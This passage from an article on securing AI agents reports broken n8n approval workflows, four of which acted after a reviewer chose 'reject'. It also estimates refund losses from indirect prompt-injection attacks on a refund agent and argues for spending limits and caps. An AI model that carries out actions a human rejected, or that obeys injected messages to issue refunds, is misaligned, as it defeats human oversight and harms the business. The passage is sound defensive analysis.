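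More dangerous failures appeared in n8n, a tool for automating business processes. Of 59 public workflows that the researchers could compare, four carried out the action after the reviewer chose "reject". Three never read the reviewer's answer, and one marked the rejected item as approved. All four contained an approval step, so an auditor who checked only that the step existed would have missed the problem. With so few workflows, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%.

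A company that replaces a careful model with a broken check could make itself less safe. Code that ignores a rejection does so every time, so a single test can reveal the fault. A weakness in a model takes much more testing to find because it may appear only once in several hundred attempts.

### A weaker model behind a check

Model judgement reduces the number of bad requests, while limits reduce the damage each one can do. Suppose an attacker sends the refund agent 1,000 messages in a day, and each success produces one refund of the largest amount the system accepts automatically. The lowest and highest success rates from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* would give these losses:

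| Controls | Model that fails 0.5% of the time | Model that fails 8.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Role check only, up to $10,000 per refund | $50,000 | $850,000 |
| $200 automatic limit | $1,000 | $17,000 |
| $200 automatic limit and $5,000 daily cap | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The competition did not test refunds, so the dollar figures are only illustrative. In this example, the weaker model with a $200 limit loses about a third as much as the stronger model with only a role check. The stronger model is still worth having because it cuts the remaining loss from $5,000 to $1,000 and leaves most of the daily cap for honest customers.

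With the limits in place, the retailer should choose its model by testing the behavior that the limits can't control. It could give each candidate model a few hundred past conversations for which staff know the right outcome, including some with customers who deserved a refund and some with customers who only asked a question.
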